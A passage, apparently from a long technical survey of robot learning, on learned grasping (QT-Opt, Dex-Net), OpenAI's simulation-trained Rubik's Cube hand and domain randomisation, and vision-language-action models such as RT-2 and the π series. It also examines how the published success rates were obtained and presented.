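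Each update needs only a recorded image, action, reward and next image, so Kalashnikov and colleagues could reuse attempts from older versions of the system and from different robots. Seven KUKA arms made 580,000 grasp attempts on about 1,000 objects. A scripted routine that succeeded 15–30% of the time made the first attempts, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. Trained on this stored data alone, the policy succeeded in 87% of attempts on new objects. Training on another 28,000 attempts, which the policy made as it learned, raised that to 96%.

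The robots also did things nobody had programmed. One knocked over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to grip. Others chased a ball that rolled out of their fingers, or picked up another object after a person pushed the first one away. In dense clutter they sometimes kept regrasping objects with little benefit.

Along with the image, the policy received whether the gripper was open and how high it was above the bin. In a shorter training run on the stored data, a version given only the image succeeded 53% of the time. Adding whether the gripper was open raised that to 58%, and adding its height as well raised it to 70%. A robot can easily measure both, but an engineer had to decide that they mattered.

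### Dex-Net and the case for keeping the physics

At about the same time, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reached high success rates without any practice on a real robot. Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Dex-Net 2.0*, started from 1,500 3D models of objects. For each one, software sampled up to 100 ways for two parallel fingers to close on opposite sides. It then calculated from geometry and friction how well each grip would hold, allowing for small errors in the object's pose, the gripper's position and the friction. A grasp counted as good if its calculated quality $E_Q$ passed a threshold $\delta$ and the gripper would not hit the object or the table:

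$$S = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } E_Q > \delta \text{ and the path is clear} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The software also simulated depth-camera images with realistic noise, producing 6.7 million labelled images. A network learned to predict $S$ from the image, and the robot took the candidate grasp with the highest prediction. Google's system selected grasps the same way, but here the labels were calculated from equations rather than obtained by lifting objects.

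The robot took 0.8 seconds to plan a grasp and succeeded in 93% of attempts on eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes. On 40 unfamiliar household objects, 68 of the 69 grasps that the network rated as robust worked, a precision of 99%. That figure leaves out every case in which the network rated no grasp as robust. Each object also lay alone on a table, which is easier than picking from a full bin.

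Dex-Net supports the perception claim but is weak evidence for the movement claim, since the robot planned one grasp and carried it out without looking again. It also assumes that objects are rigid and that friction follows the formula, the kind of assumption Dean later praised learning for removing. Some of the 40 test objects bent or had moving parts, and the grasps still held. For a two-finger grip on a household object, then, the physics an engineer could write down was good enough to replace months of robot practice.

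### Where 65%, 78% and 96% came from

In the transcript of the 2019 talk, Dean says that the success rate for objects a robot had never seen was "about 65%" in 2015, that Google's "arm farm" raised it to 78%, and that better algorithms then brought it to 96%. Dean does not say whose 65% it was. VentureBeat credited all three figures to Google. (It also reported that the pouring robot matched an eight-year-old, whereas the transcript has Dean comparing it to "a four-year-old not an eight-year-old".)

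QT-Opt grasped successfully in 96% of attempts in a test where seven robots each made 102 attempts on new objects in a bin, putting back whatever they picked up. In the QT-Opt paper, Kalashnikov and colleagues also ran the 2016 method on this test as a baseline, and it succeeded 78% of the time. Google Research's 2018 announcement, *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, gives the same two figures. The 2016 paper reported 80% on its own objects.

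The 65% figure has several possible sources. Pinto and Gupta's 66% is the only one published in 2015, but they did that work at Carnegie Mellon, not Google. The hand-engineered system in Google's 2016 paper succeeded in exactly 65 of 100 attempts. Google Research's 2016 post *Deep Learning for Robots* reports a 34% failure rate for the look-once network, which it likens to Pinto and Gupta's method. The date and wording of the talk fit Pinto and Gupta best.

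| Rate | Likely source | Robot and gripper | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Pinto and Gupta, 2015 (66%) | Baxter, parallel two-finger gripper | New objects, one look, then a blind grasp |
| 78% | Google's 2016 method, retested in 2018 | KUKA arms, two-finger gripper | New objects in a bin, put back after each grasp |
| 96% | QT-Opt, 2018 | KUKA arms, two-finger gripper | Same as for 78% |

The 78% and 96% success rates can be fairly compared, and the improvement is large, with failures falling from 22 in 100 to 4. The 65% and 78% rates come from different robots, objects and tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure three years of progress. The hand-engineered system's 65% would also be a poor baseline, because with only 100 attempts the true rate could be between about 55% and 74%.

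Even the 96% depends on the test, because a robot that puts each object back can keep picking easy ones, although the seven robots did not keep picking the same object. Kalashnikov and colleagues also gave a robot 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects, and ran this test five times. It succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but only 76% of all 30, and it cleared the bin in two of the five runs. The last objects were usually small and often stuck in a corner. The older method succeeded in 72% of the 30 attempts, so the newer one had lost most of its lead. Dean described grasping as "almost working quite reliably", but at a person's pace of roughly 400 picks an hour, even a 96% success rate would mean 16 failures an hour.

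### Outside the bin

These experiments established the perception claim for one skill, grasping. Networks that learned from raw images found and gripped objects they had never seen, without stored models of those objects. QT-Opt also supported the movement claim, since it learned when to push objects, close the gripper, let go and try again.

The experiments barely tested the claim of generality. The robot had one kind of gripper, a flat-bottomed bin and a single goal, and it did not matter which object it lifted or what happened to the object afterwards. A household robot has to pick up the mug a person asked for, hold it in a way that leaves it usable, and then put it somewhere. *End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping* (Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues, 2017) began to address the first requirement with a network in which one part recognised the class of object and another worked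 out the grip. Levine and colleagues expected their own system to do badly on shelves, in narrow cubbies or with a very different gripper, because it had trained only on flat surfaces.

Sünderhauf and colleagues built a general argument on that limitation. Physics applies everywhere, they wrote, so a robot that reasons with a physical model can handle situations it has never met, while a learned policy works only in the conditions it trained on. They also acknowledged that a physical model needs accurate values for things like mass and friction, which a robot can rarely measure, so model-based systems tend to be brittle when the robot touches objects. A learned policy can be very robust within its training conditions. The disagreement therefore depends on how easily researchers can widen those conditions.

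Training a simulated arm to reach for a randomly placed target, without grasping it, took 50 million steps. A computer cluster ran them in 24 hours, but the researchers calculated that a real robot working day and night would need 53 days.

Google responded by using more robots and reusing the data, which worked but took a lot of robot time. Kalashnikov and colleagues put the total at about 800 robot hours, but making 580,000 attempts in that time would mean one every five seconds, which looks too fast for an arm that also has to drop the object and photograph the bin. *Learning to Grasp Using Simulation* (Bai, 2019), a talk from Google's sister company X, describes seven arms running for two to three months, or roughly one attempt a minute per arm if they never stopped. Hans Peter Brøndmo, writing for Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, recalled that in 2016 learning a simple grasp with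 a 75% success rate took the equivalent of four months of one robot's time. At that rate, a lab could teach a robot one skill, or perhaps a few, but not every task in a kitchen. Bai also reported that a system trained mostly in simulation reached 94% success without the 580,000 real attempts.

Sünderhauf and colleagues also worried about objects missing from a network's training data. A recognition network can misidentify such objects with high confidence, and its confidence scores are not true probabilities. Grasping is a mild case of this problem, since the network does not have to name the object, and the robots' results on new objects were good. But errors did little harm in the bin, where the robot could drop a plastic toy and try again. With a wine glass, it would need to detect beforehand that its estimate was doubtful, and neither Google system could do that.

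Their complaint about evaluation applies to Dean's three numbers, because a single average hides the conditions in which a system fails. They proposed borrowing a method from the psychology of vision, in which experimenters change one property of a picture, such as its rotation or how much of an object is hidden, and record where performance collapses. For grasping, that would mean plotting success against object size, clutter or lighting. QT-Opt's drop from 88% to 76% as the bin emptied is a crude version of such a curve, and it is more informative than the 96%.

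The argument continued at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, which held a debate in Montreal in 2019 that was partly about deep learning. Grassmann (2025) notes in *Will Data Solve Robotics?* that there is no video of it, but Oliver Brock and Michael Milford, who had both co-written the 2018 paper, published an account of it with Aude Billard and others. In 2025 six researchers debated the question again at ICRA, arguing assigned sides although all of them personally favoured some mixture of the two. Billard argued that data is necessary but that only a model brings understanding. Russ Tedrake replied for the other side that anyone who sees enough successful demonstrations, day after day, starts to believe in data. An audience member asked about synthetic data, which Grassmann points out comes from a model itself. Dex-Net's training data came from a model in this way, so the choice between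 physics and learning is less stark than either side's slogans suggest.

### Grasping in 2025 and 2026

Learned grasping has become a standard component of research systems. The 2026 pipeline TiPToP, for example, relies on it, yet grasping still caused a failure in about one trial in six. These trials were complete tasks on varied objects, so the figure isn't comparable to QT-Opt's 96%, but it shows that grasping remains a problem. Other groups no longer train grasping separately and instead train networks on whole tasks, using large collections of human demonstrations.

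Learned grasping found paying customers in warehouses, where the work suits it. If a bin holds copies of one product, the robot can pick any of them, which is close to the test Google gave its robots. A failed pick wastes a few seconds, and a person can handle the difficult items. Jeffrey Mahler and Ken Goldberg of the Dex-Net team co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells machines that sort parcels. Pieter Abbeel, who worked on the end-to-end experiments of 2015, co-founded Covariant to sell picking software to warehouses. Amazon hired him and licensed the company's models in 2024.

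In May 2025 Amazon said that Vulcan, a warehouse robot with force sensors as well as cameras, could pick and stow about three quarters of the types of item the company stocks. That is a more modest claim than a 96% success rate might suggest. The robot passes other items to people.

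## Training in simulation: OpenAI's robot hand

Google gave its robots more practice by running more of them, while OpenAI trained a policy in a simulator and then ran it on a physical robot, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer. OpenAI's best-known results came from the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and moves its joints by pulling on tendons. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control.

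The simulator is a physics engine, a program that uses each object's shape, mass and friction to calculate how it will move over the next fraction of a second. Many computers each run a copy of the simulated hand under the current policy. Reinforcement learning improves the policy from those attempts, and the computers then run the improved version. Dropping an object does no damage, and the next attempt starts at once. For *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used 384 machines, which together produced about two years of simulated practice every hour.

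Their task was to turn a block lying in the hand's palm until it matched a target orientation to within about 23 degrees. The hand then got a new target. The reward for each step was

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle left to turn before the step and $d_{t+1}$ the angle left after it. Reaching a target earned another 5, and dropping the block cost 20.

Training also used a second network, which estimated how much reward was still to come. It received exact positions and speeds, which are available in a simulator but which a real robot can't measure well. The policy received only information that would be available on the real hand, such as the positions of its fingertips and of the block. The second network was used only during training, so the real robot didn't need the extra information.

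But no simulator gets the physics exactly right. OpenAI's simulator treated the fingertips and block as rigid, although real fingertips give a little. It also turned the joints directly, whereas tendons move them in the real hand. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so a policy can come to depend on physics that exists only in the simulator.

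### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation means training in many different simulations, all of them somewhat inaccurate. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They argued that, with enough variety, the real world may look to the network like "just another variation".

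Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated physics in the same way. At the start of each simulated attempt, software drew new values for dozens of settings. Friction ranged from 70% to 130% of its measured value, masses from 50% to 150%, and joint damping from 30% to 300%. The software also delayed some commands, added noise to the sensor readings and gave the block small random pushes.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Two fingers pinching a 90-gram cube, which weighs about 0.88 newtons, hold it only if

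$$2\mu N \ge 0.88$$

where $N$ is the force of each finger and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. If $\mu$ is always 0.5 in training, a policy can get away with 0.88 newtons per finger. On a real cube with 30% less friction, that grip slips. A policy that has met the whole range has learned either to squeeze with about 1.26 newtons or to notice slipping and react.

Reacting requires memory, so the policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. Each simulated block kept its properties throughout an attempt, so the network could work them out while handling the block. After five seconds, the network's internal state was enough to tell, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

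On the real hand, the researchers ran each policy ten times and counted how many targets it reached in a row before it dropped the block, got stuck for 80 seconds or reached 50. The policy with both randomised training and memory reached a median of 13 targets, with single runs ranging from 1 to 50. Its median in simulation was 50. On the real hand, a policy trained without any randomisation had a median of 0, and one without memory had a median of 3.5. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience in the plain simulator and about 100 years in the randomised one.

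Those runs used a motion-capture system to track the block. With three ordinary cameras instead, the median was 11.5. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling said she was "kind of amazed" by the block result, according to MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube*.

However, the skill was narrow. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the hand managed a median of 5 rotations in a row, and it never managed more than a few with a ball. The hand also kept breaking. When OpenAI reran the 2018 policy about a year later, after changes to the hand and the simulator, the policy's average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0.

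### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

In 2018 the researchers chose the randomisation ranges by hand, which took months. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it never learns the task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues automated the choice with a method they called automatic domain randomisation.

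Each setting $\lambda_i$, such as the size of the cube, has a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$, and the software draws its value evenly from between them:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H)$$

At first each setting's two limits are equal, so training takes place in a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time the software picks one limit at random, say the largest cube size. It fixes the cube at that size, draws all the other settings as usual, and runs the current policy. After enough runs, it averages the number of successes. If the average is above a set threshold, the software moves that limit outward by a fixed amount, so the task gets harder only as the policy improves. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the limit back in.

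By the end of training, the simulated cube could be 49 to 66 millimetres wide and weigh 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

Akkaya and colleagues compared the methods on the block task. After about 14 days of training on the same computers, the policy with hand-set ranges reached 2.7 targets on average on the real hand, and the policy with automatic ranges reached 13.3. A policy that trained on automatic ranges for much longer, with more computers, reached 32. In simulation, policies that trained on wide ranges from the start learned far more slowly than those whose ranges started narrow and widened gradually.

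### Solving the cube

The team had been trying to solve the Rubik's Cube since May 2017. A simulated hand solved it within two months, but the physical hand took until October 2019. Most of the work was in getting from the simulator to the robot. Irpan (2019), one of the QT-Opt researchers, wrote in a review that this timeline made the project interesting.

A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, used the cube's state to work out the turns that would solve the puzzle. Other software broke these turns into two kinds of step, flipping the whole cube to bring a new face to the top and rotating the top face by 90 degrees. The researchers used these steps because they had found the top face by far the easiest to turn. The learned policy chose the finger movements for each step.

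To do this, the policy needed to know where the cube was and how far each face had turned. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and a second network, trained only on simulated images, estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. Randomisation cut this network's orientation error on real images from 129 degrees to 7.8, while raising its error on simulated images from 4 degrees to 6.5.

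The angles of the six faces were harder to see, because the hand hides much of the cube. For most experiments the team rebuilt a commercial "smart" cube so that sensors inside it reported each face's angle over Bluetooth to within about 5 degrees. They also tried using cameras alone, on a cube whose centre stickers each had a corner cut off, because a plain square sticker looks the same after a quarter turn.

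Training took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. To test a policy, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as hard as undoing it. The full scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. The researchers ran each policy ten times.

| Training | How the system read the face angles | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
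|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months (best policy) | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The 60% and 20% success rates that OpenAI publicised are for its best policy, which succeeded in 6 of 10 trials on one test and 2 of 10 on the full scramble. With so few trials, the true rate for the full scramble could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The full scramble was a severe test, though, because it takes 26 quarter turns to solve and almost every cube needs fewer.

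The 20% success rate also makes the finger work look worse than it was. If every step were equally likely to succeed, completing all 43 steps 20% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step. To complete them 90% of the time, the hand could fail only about once in 400 steps. The actual risk varied by step, and the hand dropped the cube most often at the start, before the network had adapted to it.

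Akkaya and colleagues checked for that adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds, and wiping the network's memory partway through slowed the flips again. On the real hand, they tied fingers together, added a rubber glove and prodded the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand still completed several moves under each condition, though they did not count them. When the cube slipped, the hand usually shifted its grip and tried again.

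The project strongly supported the claim about movement, since reinforcement learning had produced finger movements that engineers had struggled to program by hand. It gave little support to the claim about generality, because those movements were for one cube in one instrumented cage. A comment signed Oliver Brock under Oitzman's *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021) says that other robots had done similar in-hand manipulation without any learning.

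### The dispute over "solving"

OpenAI titled both its paper and its announcement *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. According to Liang and Kurenkov, in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, the company had shared the work with journalists in advance, so news stories appeared the same day. The Washington Post wrote in its headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, as a human would.

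Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about deep learning, objected on Twitter that OpenAI's account was misleading. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) lists the complaints: the solving method was already in the software, the hand failed on most of the hardest cubes, it had not shown the skill on other objects, and both the hand and the cube carried special equipment. Marcus called the work "impressive, but mischaracterized" and suggested that the title say "manipulating" a Rubik's Cube.

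Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called the objections "bad faith criticism", The Next Web reported. Marcus, who had a new book out and ran his own AI company, replied that the objections were facts. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, answered in more detail. "We have results without instrumentation, but the results are weaker," he wrote about the sensors. Marcus said that the success rate without sensors was zero on the full task, and Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." Marcus's figure matches the one in OpenAI's paper for the full scramble, though the hand did complete half of the scramble twice using cameras alone.

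OpenAI's announcement names Kociemba's algorithm as the solving program and gives both success rates, and Akkaya and colleagues say plainly that finding the solution was not the problem they were working on. Marcus (2020) nevertheless argued in *The Next Decade in AI* that only a very careful reader would notice that the system was a hybrid of a symbolic program and a neural network. He used the system as evidence that AI needs both. That is a fair point about the system's design, which resembles a robot pipeline with a learned controller at the end.

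The solver has little bearing on the robotics, because turning the cube is just as hard whoever picks the turns. Irpan made this argument and was more bothered by the sensors. The announcement lists the sensor-equipped cube among its prototypes but never says that the 60% success rate depended on it. The narration in the company's video also leaves out the solver. Irpan thought OpenAI had acted in good faith but had simplified too much. The paper seems to support his view, and anyone who saw only the headline or the video would have overestimated the hand.

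### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop robotics research, a spokesperson told VentureBeat. The public learned of it the following summer, when Zaremba mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded the team. He gave his reasons in the interview, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?*

The main one was a lack of data. Zaremba said OpenAI's methods made quick progress wherever data was plentiful, which it wasn't for robots. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data that the robot generated itself. Language models had meanwhile shown the value of pretraining, in which a network first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and so picks up abilities that carry over to other tasks. Zaremba estimated that pretraining made a model's intelligence a hundred times cheaper. Robotics had no equivalent body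 of data to pretrain on.

That explanation accounts for the decision better than the hand's success rate does. The simulator could provide 13,000 years of practice at one task, but not the broad background that a language model gets from text. Zaremba said he still believed in the team's approach and that a robotics company would probably have carried on. But OpenAI's goal was general AI, and the spokesperson said other work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, was bringing faster progress.

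Zaremba said robotics could advance if somebody found a natural way to collect a great deal of robot data, or if researchers built video models as powerful as the text models of the time and then trained them to handle objects. He warned that video needed far more computing power than text and that such large models would be difficult to run fast enough to control a robot. Robotics faced several of these problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two.

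Zaremba said that if he were starting a robotics company, he would pick a task with a large market and fairly simple movements, hire many people to operate robots, collect a million recorded movements and train a network on them. He thought researchers avoided this kind of supervised learning because they were so excited about reinforcement learning, and he was repeatedly surprised by how much supervised learning could do. This was a considerable change of emphasis for Zaremba, who had led the robot hand project, which used reinforcement learning. The large labs next took an approach close to the one he described, and OpenAI has since started a second robotics team.

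### Why walking transferred better

In the same interview, Zaremba dismissed work on simulated humanoid walking, saying that people had been making simulated figures walk for years, "but none of it works in reality". That is no longer true. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, credits reinforcement learning in simulation with the widespread industrial use of four-legged and humanoid robots, but says that turning objects within the hand remains challenging.

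Robot hands and walking robots both depend on contact, but the contact in walking is much simpler. The ground stays still. Most of the moving weight is the robot's own, and its makers know how that weight is distributed. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can correct it. Randomising the friction, slope and load in simulation covers much of what a walking robot will meet.

A robot hand has to move an object whose weight and surface it must determine. Several fingertips press on the object at once, and each can stick, slip, roll or come loose in a fraction of a second. A small error in one force can make the cube fall instead of turning. *ConCent* (2026) states that for a policy to transfer, a simulation has to reproduce when, where and how each contact happens, and how force and motion develop at that contact.

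Randomisation can't supply physics that the simulator lacks. Irpan gives the example of a simulator with no magnetism, which will never predict how two magnets move, however much it varies friction and mass. Irpan also observed that the best transfer results tended to be in vision, whereas "practically all interesting robot manipulation problems are bottlenecked on dynamics".

OpenAI's announcement said that automatic randomisation "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world", but the team put a lot of effort into making its model accurate. In the real hand, as in a human one, the near part of a finger bends before the tip, whereas in the first simulation both bent together. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys to correct this. By Irpan's reading of the paper's appendix, that and further calibration raised performance from 4.8 face rotations to 14.3. The researchers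 also had to round the edges of the simulated cube's pieces, because sharp-edged pieces jammed.

### Simulation-trained hands in 2026

Newer methods have narrowed the gap for hands without closing it. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to adjust the randomised settings, with feedback on how realistic the simulation looks. The paper compares it with plain and automatic domain randomisation on the same tasks, in simulation and on a real robot:

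| Method | Pick and place, simulated | Pick and place, real | In-hand turning, simulated | In-hand turning, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation | 93.2% | 71.5% | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Automatic randomisation | 94.1% | 78.2% | 63.8% | 42.5% |
| *DexSim2Real* | 96.8% | 92.3% | 81.4% | 71.2% |

Every method's performance dropped more from simulation to the real robot when it had to turn an object within the hand than when it only had to pick one up and put it down. This fits the explanation based on contact. The new method, trained without real demonstrations, averaged 78.2% over six real tasks.

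*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports much weaker results from ten trials with the LEAP Hand, a different and simpler robot hand. A policy trained in simulation turned a cube to an average of 2.0 targets before the cube fell, and a policy trained on several kinds of hand reached only 1.1. These numbers aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 32, which came from other hardware and a far larger training run, but they show that the 2019 result did not make turning a cube a routine skill. Researchers are still working on the Rubik's Cube, as in *FINGR* (September 2026).

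Some recent progress comes from simulating touch, which OpenAI left out. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy no touch readings because the hand's fingertip sensors measured the pressure of a fluid, which also changed with temperature and the weather. In *Beyond Binary*, Pan, Coros and colleagues (2026) represent touch by the centre of pressure on a fingertip, which a simulator can get roughly right. Using this measure, policies trained only in simulation controlled a real hand without cameras as it inserted a peg into a hole and balanced a ball. *Closing the Reality Gap* combines simulated touch with careful models of the motors, and its policies also ran on a real five-fingered hand without further training.

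Irpan wondered in 2019 whether cheaper computing would eventually make randomisation sufficient on its own, or whether it would always be a first step before real robot data. *DEXTERA* (2026) supports the second possibility. Its method builds simulated practice from a single photograph, but high success in simulation did not reliably carry over to the robot. Adding a limited number of real demonstrations improved real-world success in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the three kinds of policy tested then averaged between 56% and 68%.

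## Copying human demonstrations with vision-language-action models

Google and several start-ups trained networks on recordings of people operating robots, which is roughly what Wojciech Zaremba recommended after OpenAI closed its robotics team. OpenAI backs one of the start-ups, Physical Intelligence, whose founders include Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn. Both had worked on the end-to-end experiments of 2015.

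The networks these companies train are mostly vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. QT-Opt's grasping network learned only from grasping, but a VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Before anyone records a robot movement, it can therefore match the word "mug" to a mug it has never seen. This partly makes up for the lack of robot pretraining data that Zaremba complained about. But web pages contain no motor commands, so people still have to demonstrate the movements.

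### From a recording to a movement

Suppose a lab wants a robot to put mugs on shelves. An operator steers the arms remotely while software records the camera images, the joint angles and the operator's commands, often 50 times a second. Somebody labels the recording "put the mug on the shelf". Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, given what the cameras saw. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the goal for Physical Intelligence's model of that name as

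$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

Here $o_{t-T:t}$ stands for recent images and joint angles, $C_t$ for the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next $H$ commands and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable values. The network learns to predict what the operator did next, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Training uses no reward or simulator.

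The older of the two main ways VLAs produce movements uses tokens, the units in which language models read and write. Engineers divide the range of each motion, say 10 centimetres to either side, into 256 bins slightly under a millimetre wide, and give each bin its own token. The network writes out a movement as it would write a sentence, so engineers can reuse the training methods of language models. This is slow because it takes many tokens. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, need 14 numbers at every moment, so 50 moments take 700 tokens. In January 2025 Physical Intelligence published FAST, which compresses smooth movements into far fewer tokens, and reported that it made training five times faster.

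The newer way is flow matching, which produces continuous numbers. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, describe a typical version. In training, software takes a recorded movement $a$ and some random noise $z$ and mixes them:

$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau\,a$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture, the value of $\tau$, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from noise to movement, $a - z$. When the robot acts, the software draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps.

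For example, if the recorded movement is 6 centimetres to the right and the noise is 2 centimetres to the left, the mixture halfway along is 2 centimetres to the right. The correct prediction is 8 centimetres to the right, and ten steps of 0.8 centimetres turn the noise into the recorded movement.

Starting from random noise helps when operators disagree. If half of them steer left around a saucepan and half steer right, a network trained to predict a single action with the smallest squared error will predict the average, which goes into the saucepan. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to the left route and others to the right. A network that predicts action tokens can also represent both routes, by giving each a probability of about one half.

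With either method, the network usually predicts a chunk, a short run of future movements. π0.7 predicts 50 steps, which last one second on most of its robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. The network can take up to 127 milliseconds to run, so the robot keeps following the old chunk while the next one is computed. At 50 commands a second, a five-minute chore takes 15,000 commands, but at 25 commands per chunk the network has to predict only 600 chunks. However, the robot may act on an old view for half a second or so, which can make it react late if a mug slips.

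π0.7 uses both kinds of output. A vision-language model with 4 billion adjustable values learns to predict FAST tokens, and a smaller network, with 860 million, learns flow matching by reading the larger one's internal representation. The smaller network's errors do not alter the larger one. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that training on robot actions can degrade what a pretrained network has learned about images, and this arrangement protects it.

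### Why small errors grow

As Levine and colleagues pointed out in 2015, a small mistake takes a robot trained by imitation into situations missing from the recordings. If the gripper arrives a centimetre to the left of a mug's handle, the network has few examples of how to recover, because skilled operators seldom make that mistake. It still produces some movement, perhaps one that tips the mug over, and the next camera image is even less like its training data.

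Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, and that each step costs up to 1 if the robot does the wrong thing and 0 if it does the right one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at any step while the robot is still in situations the demonstrator would have reached. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step $t$ spoils all the steps that remain. Adding up the possibilities gives

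$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

The standard bound follows, where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

If a robot makes a mistake once in a thousand steps and each mistake ruins the rest of the task, a 100-step task loses about 5 steps on average and a 200-step task about 20. Doubling the length quadruples the loss because the robot has twice as many chances to make a mistake, and each mistake ruins about twice as many steps.

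The bound describes a worst case. A robot can often still grip a mug that is a centimetre out of place, and the recordings contain some recoveries because operators fumble and correct themselves. Chunking also helps by reducing the number of decisions. But the problem remains serious for long chores, and labs have two main remedies.

The first is to collect corrections. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method in which the learned policy runs, an expert records what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the network trains again on the enlarged dataset. The data then includes situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited additional loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to $T$. Labs often have a person watch the robot and take over when it is about to fail, and π0.7's training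 data includes such interventions.

The second remedy is reinforcement learning on the real robot. Physical Intelligence used it in November 2025 for π\*0.6, which practised particular jobs such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Roughly, an extra network learns to estimate how close each moment is to success, and the policy learns to favour the actions that raised the estimate. This can make the robot faster than the operators it copied. In March 2026 the company reported that a quicker variant, meant for precise tasks, needed only a few hours of robot data. However, the robot has to practise each job separately, so the method produces specialists rather than a general-purpose robot.

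### RT-1 and RT-2

Google ran the first large tests of copying with networks of this kind. For RT-1 (2022), Anthony Brohan and colleagues recorded about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 mobile robots over 17 months, mainly in office kitchens. RT-1 produced movements as tokens three times a second, with the range of each motion divided into 256 bins. It succeeded in 97% of attempts at more than 700 instructions from its training and in 76% of attempts at new instructions that recombined familiar actions and objects. When the researchers changed the background, for example by moving the robot to a different kitchen, the success rate dropped to 59%.

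RT-1 used little web data. Its successor, RT-2 (2023), learned from the same robot demonstrations but started from vision-language models with up to 55 billion parameters. It was the first widely known vision-language-action model. In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks and succeeded 62% of the time with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32% for RT-1.

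RT-1 has two scores for unseen conditions, 76% and 32%, because "unseen" was defined differently in the two papers. The 76% is for new combinations of things found in the demonstrations, and the 32% is for things that no demonstration contained. Most later claims about generality are similarly ambiguous, so it is worth checking what exactly was new in each case.

The pretraining clearly helped with language. When told to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2's robot chose a toy dinosaur, although no operator had demonstrated that instruction. But the RT-2 researchers acknowledged that the robot had learned no new movements from the web data, only how to apply its existing ones to more objects and instructions. The results considerably strengthened the claim about perception but did less for the claim about generality.

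### The π series

By 2025 VLA developers saw generality as their main problem. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, or doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting, the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. The model controlled a mobile robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. But the best results on a difficult task generally came from fine-tuning, which means training the general model further on demonstrations of that task.

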